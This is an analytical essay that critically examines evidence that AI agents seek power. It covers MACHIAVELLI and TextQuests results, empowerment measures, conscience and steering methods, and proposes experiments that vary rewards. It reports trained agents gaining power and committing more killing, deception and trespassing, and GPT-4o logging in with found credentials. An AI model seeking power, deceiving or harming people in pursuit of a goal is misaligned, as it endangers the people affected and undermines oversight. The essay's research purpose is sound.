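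The 0.80 to 0.94 range describes how well EELMA estimates empowerment, not how well the agents play. To test whether empowerment tracks success at the games, Song and colleagues varied the models, their prompts and their memory, and compared empowerment with average discounted reward. They report strong correlations in both games but give no coefficient. Empowerment fell sharply when they stopped asking the model to reason step by step before each move, from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in Tower of Hanoi.

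Correlation coefficients are available for more realistic tasks. In WebArena, four models carried out errands on copies of four real websites. Empowerment and reward had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the sites, but no clear relationship on the fourth, a shop where the tasks also required reasoning about prices. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39. It was 0.71 in τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, but that figure is based on six data points.

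The drop to 0.39 shows that comparing empowerment between environments is risky. GPT-4o's empowerment was highest on the copy of Reddit (0.71 bits), where its average reward was lowest, and lowest on the shop's administration site (0.46 bits), where its average reward was highest. Averaging power scores over ten different stories carries a similar risk.

Empowerment can also be high for reasons unrelated to competence. On the Reddit tasks, Qwen2.5-32B went to outside websites, mostly the real Reddit, in about 40% of its attempts. This raised its empowerment without helping it finish the tasks. In the retail part of τ-bench, where every model failed more than 90% of the time, the smaller models invented invalid commands, and the variety of error messages they received counted as influence.

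In the experiment closest to power-seeking, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the shop's administration site, so an agent had to find a username and password before it could do its task. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (The estimate can be negative, although true empowerment can't.) Logging in earned no reward, and no annotator had marked it as important.

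Here a measure with no access to the reward identified the step that opened up the rest of the site, much as the lantern opens up the cellar in Zork1. It doesn't follow that GPT-4o was seeking power, because the task was impossible without logging in, and the web-agent instructions that Song and colleagues published include the address of a page of passwords. They also write that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent is power-seeking.

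## What reward-trained agents did in the games

Mujtaba and colleagues wanted to steer trained agents towards better behaviour without retraining them; they weren't testing whether AI systems seek power. Their method required agents trained only to score points, so they trained one for each of ten games, including *Battlemage*, *Undercover Agent*, *Metahuman Inc.* and *A Midsummer Night's Choice*. Each agent then played its own game ten times.

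Each agent had practiced its game extensively by then. Most playthroughs last around 100 steps, so 50,000 training steps are about 500 playthroughs. The benchmark's original training code runs 16 copies of a game at once and appears to count the steps in each copy separately. If Mujtaba and colleagues kept that setting, the total is nearer 8,000 playthroughs.

### How the agent scores an option

Networks that learn Atari games usually have one output for each joystick action, which works because the actions never change. A story offers different options in every scene, so a fixed set of outputs can't cover them. He, Chen and colleagues (2015) designed the DRRN for this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*. Their example of a choice-based game is a scene in which a cat blocks the front door, and the player can step over it or return its stare.

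The DRRN reads the options instead. One network turns the text of the scene into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for each option. A third function, g, combines the two lists into an estimate of the discounted future points:

Q(scene, option) = g(numbers for the scene, numbers for the option)

He et al. mostly used the inner product for g, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Suppose a guard blocks a gate, and the scene is encoded as (2, 1). If paying the guard is encoded as (1.5, 1), its estimate is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4. If insulting the guard is encoded as (−1, 0.5), its estimate is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 0.5 = −1.5.

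During training, the agent sometimes takes options other than the one with the highest estimate, so that it can discover if it was wrong about them. The method from He and colleagues makes the probability of each option proportional to e^(αQ), where Q is the option's estimate and a larger α makes the agent follow its estimates more closely. At the gate, the agent pays the guard about 75% of the time when α is 0.2 and 99.6% of the time when α is 1.

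Training then adjusts the estimates as in the Zork1 example. In *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), the quantity that it makes smaller is

loss = (r + γ × the highest Q in the next scene − Q for the chosen option)²

If paying the guard earns 1 point and the best option beyond the gate has an estimated value of 5, the target with γ at 0.9 is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The old estimate was 4, so the loss is 1.5² = 2.25, and training adjusts both networks to reduce it. The agent also stores its moves and later trains on random samples of them, so it learns from each move more than once.

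The same two networks handle every scene, so learning about one guard also changes the estimates for options with similar wording elsewhere. He et al. found that their network coped with paraphrases of options it had seen in training. This helps an agent play well but makes its power scores harder to interpret. An agent that has earned points by taking a purse in chapter two may favour taking another in chapter six, which would raise its money total even if the second purse earns no points and has no later use.

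Mujtaba and colleagues' modified version leaves out the part that composes commands, because the games list the options. It encodes those options with DeBERTa, a language model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text.

### Points, power and wrongdoing

The trained agents earned about two and a half times the random agent's share of the available points, and gained more of all four kinds of power. Mujtaba and colleagues ran the same games with Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, under four sets of instructions. Two of the sets asked the model to play as a good and moral person, and two had it reason about the options before choosing.

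| Agent | Points | Physical | Money | Social influence | Well-being | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.67 | 173.18 | 150.93 | 167.29 | 164.43 | 163.67 |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.84 | 100.00 | 102.84 | 98.60 | 100.78 | 100.96 |
| Llama 2 7B, moral appeal | 12.39 | 100.17 | 97.09 | 83.82 | 104.20 | 99.35 |
| Llama 2 7B, reasoning | 11.92 | 99.59 | 102.58 | 95.26 | 97.26 | 99.06 |
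| Llama 2 7B, reasoning and moral appeal | 12.26 | 98.11 | 92.80 | 95.67 | 96.37 | 96.79 |

The total isn't a plain average of the four kinds. With the moral appeal and no reasoning, Llama's four scores average 96.32, but its total is 99.35. Its social influence fell by 16% but the total hardly changed, so social influence probably has little weight in the total.

The trained agents also committed more of all ten kinds of wrongdoing that Mujtaba and colleagues tracked, with scores ranging from 130.31 for spying to 197.31 for trespassing. Killing rose to 162.21, deception to 141.78, and harm to other characters' well-being to 176.62. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, describes a similar outcome in the benchmark's original experiments, where agents trained without ethical guardrails were the best at reaching their goals and behaved unethically most often.

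Power, killing and trespassing all rose together, which is a little suspicious because longer playthroughs alone could raise them by similar amounts. A game whose points lie along a violent and lucrative route would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which happened. The average number of scenes per playthrough would help, but Mujtaba and colleagues don't give it for the trained and random agents. Among the examples they display, the path through *Avatar of the Wolf* is short and the path through *Battlemage* is long.

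To correct for this problem, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) recommend dividing the total for harmful actions by the number of steps whenever playthroughs differ in length. Their benchmark, *TextQuests*, adds up the harmful actions in each playthrough and uses 25 text adventures by the 1980s company Infocom. Two of the paper's four authors, Andy Zou and Dan Hendrycks, also helped create MACHIAVELLI.

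### One average, ten very different games

Like the money scores, the scores for the other three kinds of power vary widely between games. For each kind, the standard deviation is about as large as the average.

| Kind of power | Average | Standard deviation | Standard error | Standard errors above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 173 | 193 | 61 | 1.2 |
| Money | 151 | 144 | 46 | 1.1 |
| Social influence | 167 | 175 | 55 | 1.2 |
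| Well-being | 164 | 157 | 50 | 1.3 |

The last two columns are this report's calculations from Mujtaba and colleagues' figures. The standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by √10, estimates how far an average of ten games is likely to stray from the average over many such games. Each average is only a little more than one standard error above the random agent's 100. By the usual t-test, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear about a quarter of the time even if training made no difference on average. Researchers normally want a gap of more than two standard errors, or about 2.3 with only ten games.

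That test works best when scores cluster evenly around their average, and these almost certainly don't. A standard deviation of 193 around an average of 173 is hard to get without a few very high scores. For example, nine games at 112 and one at 722 would produce both figures. The trained agents would then gain more physical power than the random agent in every game, but only 12% more in nine of the ten. Seven games at 53 and three at 453 would also produce both figures, but the trained agents would then gain only about half as much physical power as the random agent in seven of the ten games.

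Another comparison by Mujtaba and colleagues makes the second case unlikely. They tested whether the trained agents' scores differed, game by game, from the same agents' scores under steering. One set of steered agents can roughly stand in for the random agent, because their physical scores were close to its scores, averaging 97 with a standard deviation of 8. For skewed data they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the ten differences by size and so keeps one huge score from dominating the result. Seven games at 53 and three at 453 would not show a significant difference on this test, because the seven lower scores would offset the three higher ones.

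The trained agents differed significantly from random play in physical power, social influence and well-being. So they probably gained more physical power than random play in most of the ten games, and one or a few extreme games probably raised the average. "Somewhat more in most games" is therefore a safer summary than "64% more".

The trained agents' average for money was higher, but the increase did not pass the test. Mujtaba and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the high variability of the agents' scores and the small number of games. Still, of the kinds of power measured, the evidence of a consistent increase is weakest for money, which is the clearest example of a resource that could serve many goals.

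The standard deviations are large for killing, deception and harm as well as for power, which might mean that the same game or two produced very high scores on everything. Such scores need not reflect extreme greed, since they could also arise if a random player tends to die early in some game while the trained agent reaches the end. This is a guess, and checking the scores for each game would quickly confirm it or rule it out.

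Mujtaba and colleagues trained one reward-only agent per game, so the ten playthroughs show how much that agent's play varies, but not how much results vary between training runs. A second training run on the same game might produce an agent that takes a different route through the story.

### Games where points and harm go together

Researchers usually report results only on the 30 games in MACHIAVELLI's test set. For this set, the benchmark's creators chose games in which agents trained to maximise reward did badly on the behavioural measures, meaning games where points and harm rise together. The published code apparently contains only a fixed list of the games, without the calculation that produced it.

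This is a serious problem for estimating how often training on points leads to bad behaviour, because a finding that trained agents behave worse than random ones in these 30 games partly reflects how the games were chosen. If trained agents averaged 164 on power in the 30 test games and 82 in the other 104, they would average about 100 over all 134 games, the same as the random agent.

Mujtaba and colleagues chose their ten games from the 30. They dropped the two longest, grouped the rest by their most frequent kinds of wrongdoing, and kept the ten that appeared most often across the groups. They also required every game to include all ten kinds of wrongdoing, from killing to unfairness, so a gentle story had little chance of being chosen.

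The steering results suggest that the selection affected the power scores too, even though the creators' criterion concerned harm in general and not power specifically. When Mujtaba and colleagues pushed their agents towards or away from particular kinds of wrongdoing, power-seeking tended to rise and fall with killing, physical harm and stealing. Choosing games where points go with harm will therefore tend to select games where points go with power.

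The selection suited the purpose of Mujtaba and colleagues, who needed badly behaved agents to test whether a method can restrain them. But it matters when someone uses the scores as evidence for instrumental convergence. If money and influence help with most goals, trained agents should gain more of them than random agents in most of the 134 games, including those where nobody had noticed a link between points and harm. This prediction could most easily fail in the 104 games that were left out.

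A small laboratory could run that test. Mujtaba and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single graphics card and report that training took several hours per agent and game. At five hours each, training 104 more agents would take about three weeks.

### Trained agents and untrained language models

The trained agents had a total power score of about 164, compared with about 100 for Llama 2 7B. But the trained agents had hundreds or thousands of playthroughs to learn what each choice led to, while Llama had no training on the games and chose each option on first sight. The difference in scores therefore doesn't show that language models are less inclined to seek power. The original experiments with language models had the same imbalance in training.

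Llama earned 12.84% of the points with the standard instructions and 11.92% with reasoning, while random choice earned 11.98%. A model that plays about as well as random choice will also gain about as much power, whether or not it is inclined to seek it, so the comparison means little. The moral appeal made little difference to Llama's total power, perhaps because there was little power-seeking to restrain.

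The objection doesn't apply to the comparison between trained and random agents, where training is supposed to differ because the comparison is meant to test its effect.

Llama 2 7B was weak even by the standards of 2024, and it is far behind the models of 2026. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, on which Llama 2 7B got −1.86 and Llama 3 70B got 4.58. *Representation Engineering* (2023) reported slightly higher results for Llama 2 on all 30 test games than Mujtaba and colleagues found on their ten, which the different set of games could explain. The 7B model had a reward of 19.5 and a power score of 106.2, and the larger 13B model had 17.7 and 105.4.

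Ren and colleagues, who include three of MACHIAVELLI's creators, also looked for a trend across chat models. They scored every test so that higher meant safer, and found a rank correlation of −46.1% between capability and the power score, which means more capable models tended to gain more power. But a rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, and they report few major changes in MACHIAVELLI scores from one model to another. The correlation could therefore come from small but consistent differences among models that all score close to 100.

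Newer power scores are also close to 100. As *porting machiavelli to inspect* explains, a random agent scores 100 on this scale for both power and achievements, which are particular scenes that the model tries to reach. A June 2026 evaluation in Inspect Evals' *MACHIAVELLI*, part of a public collection of AI tests, covers three models on all 30 games. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 98.99 for power and 134.40 for achievements, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 94.40 and 85.61, and the small open model Qwen3-4B scored 101.09 and 121.84. Sonnet therefore unlocked about a third more achievements than random play while gaining slightly less power.

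This is mild evidence that playing better in these games doesn't automatically bring more power, even though the creators chose them because they link points to harm. The evidence is only mild because the evaluation ran each game once per model, and Haiku's below-random achievements suggest that a single run can be noisy. The benchmark also picks a random option when a model fails to give a valid answer, which pulls the model's scores towards 100. The tested models are no longer the strongest available, since Claude Fable 5 came out the day after the tests described in *porting machiavelli to inspect*.

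A bigger limitation is that the models saw only the current scene, with no record of earlier ones. A player who can't remember acquiring an army unless the scene mentions it would struggle to acquire one in chapter two for use in chapter nine. A low score under these conditions is weak evidence about whether the same model would gather resources if it could plan across the whole story.

TextQuests comes closer to a fair test, because the models keep the full history of the game and can return to any earlier point. Phan and colleagues limited each run to 500 steps, so surviving longer could add little to the totals. Without hints, GPT-5 made 37.8% of the possible progress and had a harm score of 17.2. With the games' official hint booklets, its progress rose to 70.0% and its harm score to 21.8. With the booklets, Claude Opus 4.1 doubled its progress from 33.9% to 68.0%, and its harm score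 rose from 19.1 to 22.1. OpenAI's o3 nearly doubled its progress, and its harm score fell slightly.

In those games, models from 2025 could get much further with little extra harm. Phan and colleagues measured progress by the puzzles and milestones needed to finish the story, because they consider the games' built-in points a weak proxy for progress. They didn't measure power, so the models may also have gathered more money or influence without it showing in the results.

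The Center for AI Safety, where MACHIAVELLI co-creator Hendrycks works, still uses the benchmark, but not mainly to study power. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes MACHIAVELLI as a test of strategic deception and lists it among six tests that make up a risk index for leading models. The index averages the six results, so a model's position on it doesn't show how much power the model gained.

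## Whether the games reward power directly

When a game rewards power directly, as with the jewelled egg, an agent that gains power shows only that training on reward works. The score of 163.67 supports instrumental convergence only if such rewards don't account for most of it. The games' scripts give some reason to think they do, but an experiment with a better-behaved agent complicates that conclusion.

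### One choice in three games

Take a game with two moves. On the first, the player accepts or declines a noble title. Accepting carries 10 units of annotated power, and nothing else in the game carries any. On the second move, the player may be able to visit a palace library and find a manuscript worth 10 points. With γ at 0.9, the manuscript is worth 9 points from the start. Three versions of the game differ only in why the title matters:

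- **Payment:** accepting the title earns 5 points on the spot, and anyone can use the library.
- **Admission:** the title earns nothing, but the library admits only nobles. Everyone else spends the second move at a market, which earns 2 points.
- **One road:** the title earns nothing and the library admits everyone, but the only road to it runs through the ceremony. A player who declines goes home, and the story ends.

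| Version | Accept the title | Decline it | Accept it, then lose it before reaching the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 14 | 9 | 14 |
| Admission | 9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| One road | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Accepting is optimal in every version, so a well-trained agent always finishes with 10 units of power. A random agent accepts half the time and averages 5. The trained agent therefore scores 200 in all three versions, and the score doesn't show which version it was playing.

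The last column separates them. Admission is the only version in which the player needs the title after getting it, so it is the one that fits Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument. The fit is modest, because a title that opens one library helps with only one goal. In One road, the player needs to stay in the story, and the title comes with staying. Declining closes off everything else, so the theorems about keeping options open apply to that choice. But they explain why the player attends the ceremony, and the title is incidental.

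The table also implies that if something discourages the agent from accepting, declining would leave it with 64% of its points in Payment, 20% in Admission and none in One road. So an agent that gives up power should lose a large share of its points under all three explanations, unless the power was worth little. If the title in Payment earned 0.7 points instead of 5, the agent would still learn to accept it every time, but it could decline and keep 93% of its points.

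### How authors hand out points

*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) describes the reward-trained agents in MACHIAVELLI as learning only from the achievements they earn. Choice of Games publishes two of the ten games that Mujtaba and colleagues used, *MetaHuman Inc.* and *Slammed!*. Under its guide for authors, *Achievements in ChoiceScript*, each game has 1,000 points to divide among at most 100 achievements, each worth at most 100 points.

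The guide's sample code gives 100 points for killing a dragon, 50 for romancing it without killing it, and 50 for discovering a secret in its lair. Achievements are meant to encourage players to find them, and Choice of Games recommends having at least one worth 100 points because players' friends are more likely to notice it. An author can therefore reward conquest directly, but the rules don't tie points to wealth or rank, and an author can also reward romance and curiosity.

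*MetaHuman Inc.*, in which the player runs a company that sells human enhancements, has achievements that clearly reward power directly. RAWG, a database of video games, lists one for becoming the most powerful human being in the world and another for being respected as a feared CEO. It also lists achievements for catching a glimpse of a mystery assailant and for travelling backward through time and space.

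Players report that the time-travel achievement comes from losing the climactic battle so badly that the character is stranded on an alien world, where a time machine sends the character back to the beginning of the story. If the benchmark's version of the game keeps that restart, the reward for losing the battle would raise an agent's power score, because the agent would go through the story again and collect many of the same power labels a second time.

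Money is also useful within the same game. The press kit for Choice of Games' *MetaHuman Inc* describes a choice between saving the world from the company's mistakes and embezzling enough money and power to flee the country. A player's guide to winning recommends putting spare money into research, since outside investments often lose it. One game can therefore contain both Payment and Admission, and an agent's total for money would combine the two.

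The way these games are written creates many opportunities for Admission. In *4 Common Mistakes in Interactive Novels*, Fabulich (2011) advises writers to use delayed branching, in which a choice changes what happens in a later chapter instead of splitting the story at once, because he argues that a story with many choices is impossible to write if each one splits it immediately. In *Choice of the Dragon*, for example, a dragon that chooses brutality in the first chapter can later beat a group of heroes in a fair duel, while a dragon that chooses finesse has to trap them. Wealth and influence could help a player later in the same way.

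A review in SPAG, a magazine about interactive fiction, describes *Slammed!*, a story about professional wrestling, as mostly linear, with three possible endings and bad events that the player largely can't avoid. Most choices change details of the story or lead to optional side-quests and achievements. In a game like this, a trained agent would probably gain more power than a random one mainly by staying in the story longer.

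### Points for wrongdoing

Mujtaba and colleagues support the objection that the games reward power directly. They suggest that the trained agents' scores vary so much between games because points are tied to unethical behaviour. They also note that in some scenes an agent must commit a violation to progress or unlock an achievement.

Swoboda and Lauwaert give examples of achievements that reward harm directly and of others that only may involve it. In *Cliffhanger: Challenger of Tomorrow*, one achievement is for eliminating the villain, Sir Percy Renfrew, so an agent pursuing points has a reason to shoot him. Another achievement, "Kill a Wish", requires the player to be very mean to a child. Solving a mystery is harmless in itself but may involve trespassing. In the benchmark's original experiments, the researchers had told the best-behaved language model both to act morally and to ignore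 achievements. Swoboda and Lauwaert infer that acting morally partly conflicts with earning achievements.

All of this concerns wrongdoing, which only partly overlaps with power. Steering agents away from killing and stealing also tended to lower their power, but being cruel to a child, for example, brings in no money. A game could therefore reward cruelty heavily without rewarding wealth.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, measured how often older games reward immoral actions. They spent six months marking morally significant events in the source code of 25 Infocom adventures, then followed expert walkthroughs that reach the maximum score. In these walkthroughs, 17.2% of the rewarded actions were immoral. In one game, the player earns points for gruesomely killing a lizard but none for helping an old man.

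The 17.2% figure shows that those games often reward harm directly. Showing that points favour harm would also require the share of unrewarded actions that are immoral. If that were also 17%, immoral actions would be no more likely to earn points than other actions. The equivalent comparison for power would be easy in MACHIAVELLI, where the labels cover both points and power. A researcher could compare the power labels on scenes that do and don't award points, without training any agents.

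### The agent with an artificial conscience

Mujtaba and colleagues also trained a second agent for each game, using a method from the benchmark's creators. While this agent learns, a language model scores every option for immorality, harm to others' well-being and power-seeking. If a score passes a threshold, the agent's estimate for that option falls by a fixed penalty:

Q′ = Q − λ if the option looks harmful, and Q′ = Q otherwise

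where Q is the estimate of future points and λ is the penalty. Suppose an agent can bribe a guard, with an estimate of 4, or talk its way past, with an estimate of 3.5. A penalty of 1 lowers the bribe to 3, so the agent talks. If talking were worth only 2, the agent would still pay the bribe.

The agent with this artificial conscience earned 27.65% of the available points and had a total power of 106.31, compared with 29.67% and 163.67 for the agent trained on points alone. The random agent earned about 12% of the points and had a total power of 100. Relative to the random agent, the agent with the conscience kept 89% of the points-only agent's advantage in points and 10% of its advantage in power.

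| Kind of power | Trained on points alone | With artificial conscience | Share of the excess over 100 that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 173.18 | 108.80 | 88% |
| Money | 150.93 | 112.67 | 75% |
| Social influence | 167.29 | 102.04 | 97% |
| Well-being | 164.43 | 104.28 | 93% |
| Total | 163.67 | 106.31 | 90% |

Taken at face value, these figures suggest that most of the extra power was unnecessary for scoring. If points had been available only on high-power routes, an agent that avoided those routes should have lost far more than two percentage points. The figures also count against the idea that the games award many points directly for power, because an agent that turned down a high-scoring title would lose those points.

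But these results fit no better with the view that the power was a useful means. In Admission, an agent that declines the title loses 80% of its points, whereas in the real games the extra power seems to have contributed little to the score. It may have had a small value, either because the games rewarded it directly or because it was useful, and a small value is enough to sway an agent that always takes the option with the highest estimate. Or it may have been a by-product of the route the agent happened to learn.

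The form of the penalty makes a small loss of points more likely, because an agent trained this way gives up power only where doing so loses it fewer points than the penalty would. Power fell a lot while points fell only a little, most likely because much of that power made little difference to the score.

There is also a problem with the averages. Suppose the results for individual games looked like this:

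| Game | Points, trained on points alone | Points, with conscience | Power, trained on points alone | Power, with conscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine games | 28 | 28 | 110 | 106 |
| The tenth game | 45 | 25 | 647 | 109 |
| Average of all ten | 29.7 | 27.7 | 163.7 | 106.3 |

These invented games reproduce the real averages almost exactly. In nine of them, the agent has hardly any extra power to explain. In the tenth, it has an enormous amount, and giving that up lowers its score from 45 points to 25, a loss equal to two achievements of the highest value that Choice of Games allows. Someone who saw only the averages would miss this loss and conclude that giving up power hardly lowers the agent's score.

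The real scores may not be so lopsided, but their large standard deviations suggest that a few games contribute much of the excess. Plotting the points lost in each game against the power lost would settle the question. Each agent was also trained only once per game, so some of the two-point difference could be luck.

The two agents may also have taken quite different routes. With the conscience, all ten kinds of wrongdoing fell along with power. Trespassing, for example, fell from 197.31 to 102.29. The new agent might have avoided each kind separately, but every total would also fall if the original agent had learned to repeat a loop of scenes and the new one hadn't, even if the new agent wasn't avoiding power as such.

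An earlier experiment suggests that the price of good behaviour rises as an agent gets further into a game. Hendrycks and colleagues added a conscience to an agent for the Infocom games, with a penalty large enough to rule out almost any command that looked immoral. They measured immorality by adding up the severity, from 1 to 3, of each immoral act towards others:

| Player | Average immorality | Share of the remaining score earned |
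|---|---|---|
| Agent without a conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Agent with a conscience | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Agent with a conscience that knows the labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

The agent could have earned its few points with almost no harm. The experts took few unnecessary immoral actions but still had a harm total of 14.12, so finishing those games requires a fair amount of harm. However, they did much less harm per percentage point of progress than the agent without a conscience (0.14 compared with 0.85), so much of a weak player's harm does not help it progress.

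Mujtaba and colleagues' agents earn about 30% of the points, so they are far from finishing. Their results are consistent with power being easy to avoid early in a story and hard to avoid later, when the most ambitious achievements become possible.

### Steering a trained agent

Mujtaba and colleagues call their own steering method test-time policy shaping. They trained classifiers to predict whether an option involves a given trait, such as killing or money, and then combined two sets of probabilities:

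chance of an option = (1 − α) × its chance under the points agent + α × its chance under the classifier

With α at 0.2, a fifth of the choices in effect come from the classifier. The researchers could steer agents towards a trait as well as away from it. They steered a separate agent for each trait, so the totals below for steered agents are averages over many agents.

| Agent | Points | Total power |
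|---|---|---|
| Trained on points alone | 29.67 | 163.67 |
| With artificial conscience | 27.65 | 106.31 |
| Steered away from a trait, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 103.1 |
| Steered towards a trait, α = 0.2 | 19.3 | 108.8 |
| Steered away from a trait, α = 0.8 | 13.0 | 89.9 |
| Steered towards a trait, α = 0.8 | 14.4 | 112.9 |
| Random | 11.98 | 100 |

The lightest steering shown removed about as much power as the conscience did, but it reduced reward by over ten percentage points instead of two. Mujtaba and colleagues interpret results like these as a necessary trade-off between reward and ethical behaviour, which would suggest that success in these games requires harm and power.

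But steering the agent towards wrongdoing and power lost it just as many points. If it lost points because it had to behave well, then pushing it to behave badly should have lost it fewer. Power also fell whichever way the agent was steered. At an α of 0.2, the agent that Mujtaba and colleagues steered towards social influence scored 112.91 for it, while the unsteered agent scored 167.29. Most of the fall at low α must therefore come from something other than the direction of steering.

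One candidate is the way the method samples from the points agent. Mujtaba and colleagues' formula makes each option's probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the agent's estimate for that option. It omits the factor that He and colleagues fitted to each game, and the agent can often take an option that it rates second best. If there are two options and their estimates differ by half a point, the agent takes the higher-rated one 62% of the time and has less than a 1% chance of doing so ten times in a row. With a gap of two points, those chances rise to 88% and 28%.

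An agent that always took the option with the highest estimate would never make these slips. The paper doesn't make clear whether the unsteered agent earned its 29.67 this way. If it did, both the steering and the change to sampling hurt the steered agents' results.

The scores have roughly the shape one would expect in that case. They drop by about 10.5 points as α rises from 0 to 0.2, then by between 1 and 2.5 points for each further step of 0.2 up to 1. A straight line through the scores from 0.2 onward reaches about 20.6 at an α of 0, whichever way the agents were steered. That is nine points below the unsteered agent's actual score.

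The straight line may be misleading, though, because mistakes compound. The classifiers are also noisy. The social influence classifier catches 87% of the options that have the label, but its published accuracy figures imply that only about 15% of the options it flags have it. If half of the classifier's choices are wrong for scoring purposes, even a points agent that makes no mistakes of its own would get ten choices in a row right only 35% of the time at an α of 0.2. The first noise added would therefore lower the score the most, even if sampling did not change.

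Sampling probably explains part of the fall, but these figures can't show how much. Running the unsteered agents twice, once with sampling and once always taking the action with the highest estimate, would measure the effect of sampling directly, without new training.

Comparing agents steered in opposite directions at the same α avoids most of this difficulty, since the sampling is the same. With α at 0.8, agents steered towards a trait earned 14.4% of the points, and agents steered away earned 13.0%. The difference is only weak evidence that points are tied to wrongdoing and power, partly because it is small and partly because the classifiers determine most of the choices at that setting, so neither group pursues points very effectively.

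### Power is rewarded in human life too

A defender of the power scores could reply that the real world also rewards power. Companies pay executives more than clerks, and investors reward firms that grow. If an agent learns to gain power because its environment rewards power, the games may be realistic, and the agent is no safer just because the reward is direct.

This is right as a warning about particular agents. A company that trains an agent on revenue should expect it to pursue revenue, and some ways of doing that would harm other people. But the warning depends on knowing the agent's reward. The convergence thesis is supposed to apply even when we don't know an agent's goal, or when the goal has nothing to do with money. An agent that accumulates money because it was rewarded for doing so gives no information about how an agent trained to fold laundry would behave.

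The comparison with salaries also conflates two versions of the title game. People want a salary largely because they can spend it on other things, which makes it like the title in Admission. Points in a text game have no such use. A player who becomes the most powerful human being in the world and then reaches the end of the story earns an achievement but has no further use for the power. Human life may well be good evidence that money serves many goals, but we had that evidence before anyone trained an agent on a text game.

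Game writers probably copied the usefulness of power from life to some extent, so that the points reflect it indirectly, since readers expect a duke to get through doors that are closed to a beggar. But writers also award points to make players explore, and the result can be very different from what is rewarded in life. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a game in which blowing pepper in a butler's face goes unpunished, and another in which torture brings the same penalty as ruffling some leaves. In life, the butler might fight back or call the police, and such risks make many ways of gaining power less attractive. A game that leaves them out will make power seem worth having more often than it is.

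The reply would be stronger if agents still gained money and influence in games whose points had nothing to do with either. Researchers can test this by changing the reward.

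## Experiments that change the reward

The theorems compare many reward functions in one environment, but each agent in the games learned from a single scoring rule. Researchers could test more reward functions by keeping a game's scenes and choices, changing where the game awards points, training a new agent on each version, and counting how often the agents choose the branch with more POWER. Searches of arXiv turn up no such study in a text game. The experiment should be feasible, since *Baselines for Reinforcement Learning in Text Games* (2018) notes that the endings of choice-based games can have different rewards.

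### Moving the points around

In a hypothetical story, a duke offers the player a captain's commission. Accepting it is annotated as 10 units of power, and nothing else in the story is annotated as power. A player who accepts can finish the story by winning a battle, negotiating a peace or deserting, and one who declines can finish on a farm or in a monastery. All five endings are equally far away, and the author gives 10 points for winning the battle and none for anything else.

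An agent that learns this game well accepts the commission and gains 10 units of power. A random agent accepts half the time and averages 5, so the trained agent's power score is 200. Now move the 10 points to each ending in turn and train a new agent each time:

| Ending that earns the points | Trained agent's choice | Annotated power |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the battle | Accept | 10 |
| Negotiating a peace | Accept | 10 |
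| Deserting | Accept | 10 |
| The farm | Decline | 0 |
| The monastery | Decline | 0 |
| Average | Accepts in 60% of versions | 6 |

An average of 6 gives a power score of 120. So in the original game, only 20 of the 100 points above random play come from the story's structure, and the other 80 come from where the author put the prize. With rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and γ close to 1, accepting leads to a POWER of 3/4 and declining to a POWER of 2/3. Accepting is therefore the higher-POWER branch, and the agents choose it in three of the five versions. The share is the same if the author gives every ending a different score, because the highest score belongs to a captain's ending in 72 of the 120 possible arrangements.

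The result would be reversed if the commission led to two endings and declining led to three. The agents would then accept in only two of the five versions, for a score of 80. The author's original version would still produce a score of 200.

Anyone with the story's map can work all this out for perfect players by counting endings. Studying a real game could answer two further questions. The first is whether the scenes that annotators labelled as gains in power are the ones that lead to more endings, which a researcher could check from the scripts and labels. The second is whether agents as imperfect as the DRRN ones behave as the count predicts, which can only be found out by training them.

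Weak training can hide the effect almost completely. Random play reaches each captain's ending one time in six but each of the other endings one time in four, because the captain's branch splits three ways. Suppose agents learn from only three random playthroughs, then head for the points if they have found them and otherwise answer the duke at random. Across the five versions, they would accept the commission only 51% of the time. The researchers should therefore also report how often each agent found the points.

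Experimenters would also need to decide where the points may go. If any scene can receive them, a long branch full of near-identical scenes will attract agents for the same reason that Thorstad's Dreamland does. Moving points only among endings, or among scenes that already carry achievements, would avoid most of this problem. Experimenters should count choices as well as add up power, because trained agents may survive longer than random ones in every version. The computing time is modest. If training takes five hours per agent, 20 versions of each of ten games would take about six weeks on one graphics card.

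### Three more changes to a game

Moving the points around shows how many goals power helps with, but it is less good at showing why an agent gained power in the original game. To help explain that, researchers could also remove all the points for gaining power, lengthen the agent's planning horizon by raising γ, or rewrite the story so that power doesn't affect later choices.

The game about the noble title shows what each explanation predicts. In Payment the title earns points on the spot, in Admission it opens the library, and in One road it merely comes with the route there. If agents with no reason to prefer either choice pick at random, the changes would give these scores:

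| Version | Original game, γ = 0.9 | Same game, γ = 0 | No points for the title | Title has no later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 200 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Admission | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| One road | 200 | 100 | 200 | 200 |

Each version has its own pattern of results across the three changes, so together they identify which version the agent was playing. Moving the points is still necessary, because the three changes can't show how many goals the title serves. In Admission, swapping the library's 10 points with the market's 2 should lead the agent to refuse the title.

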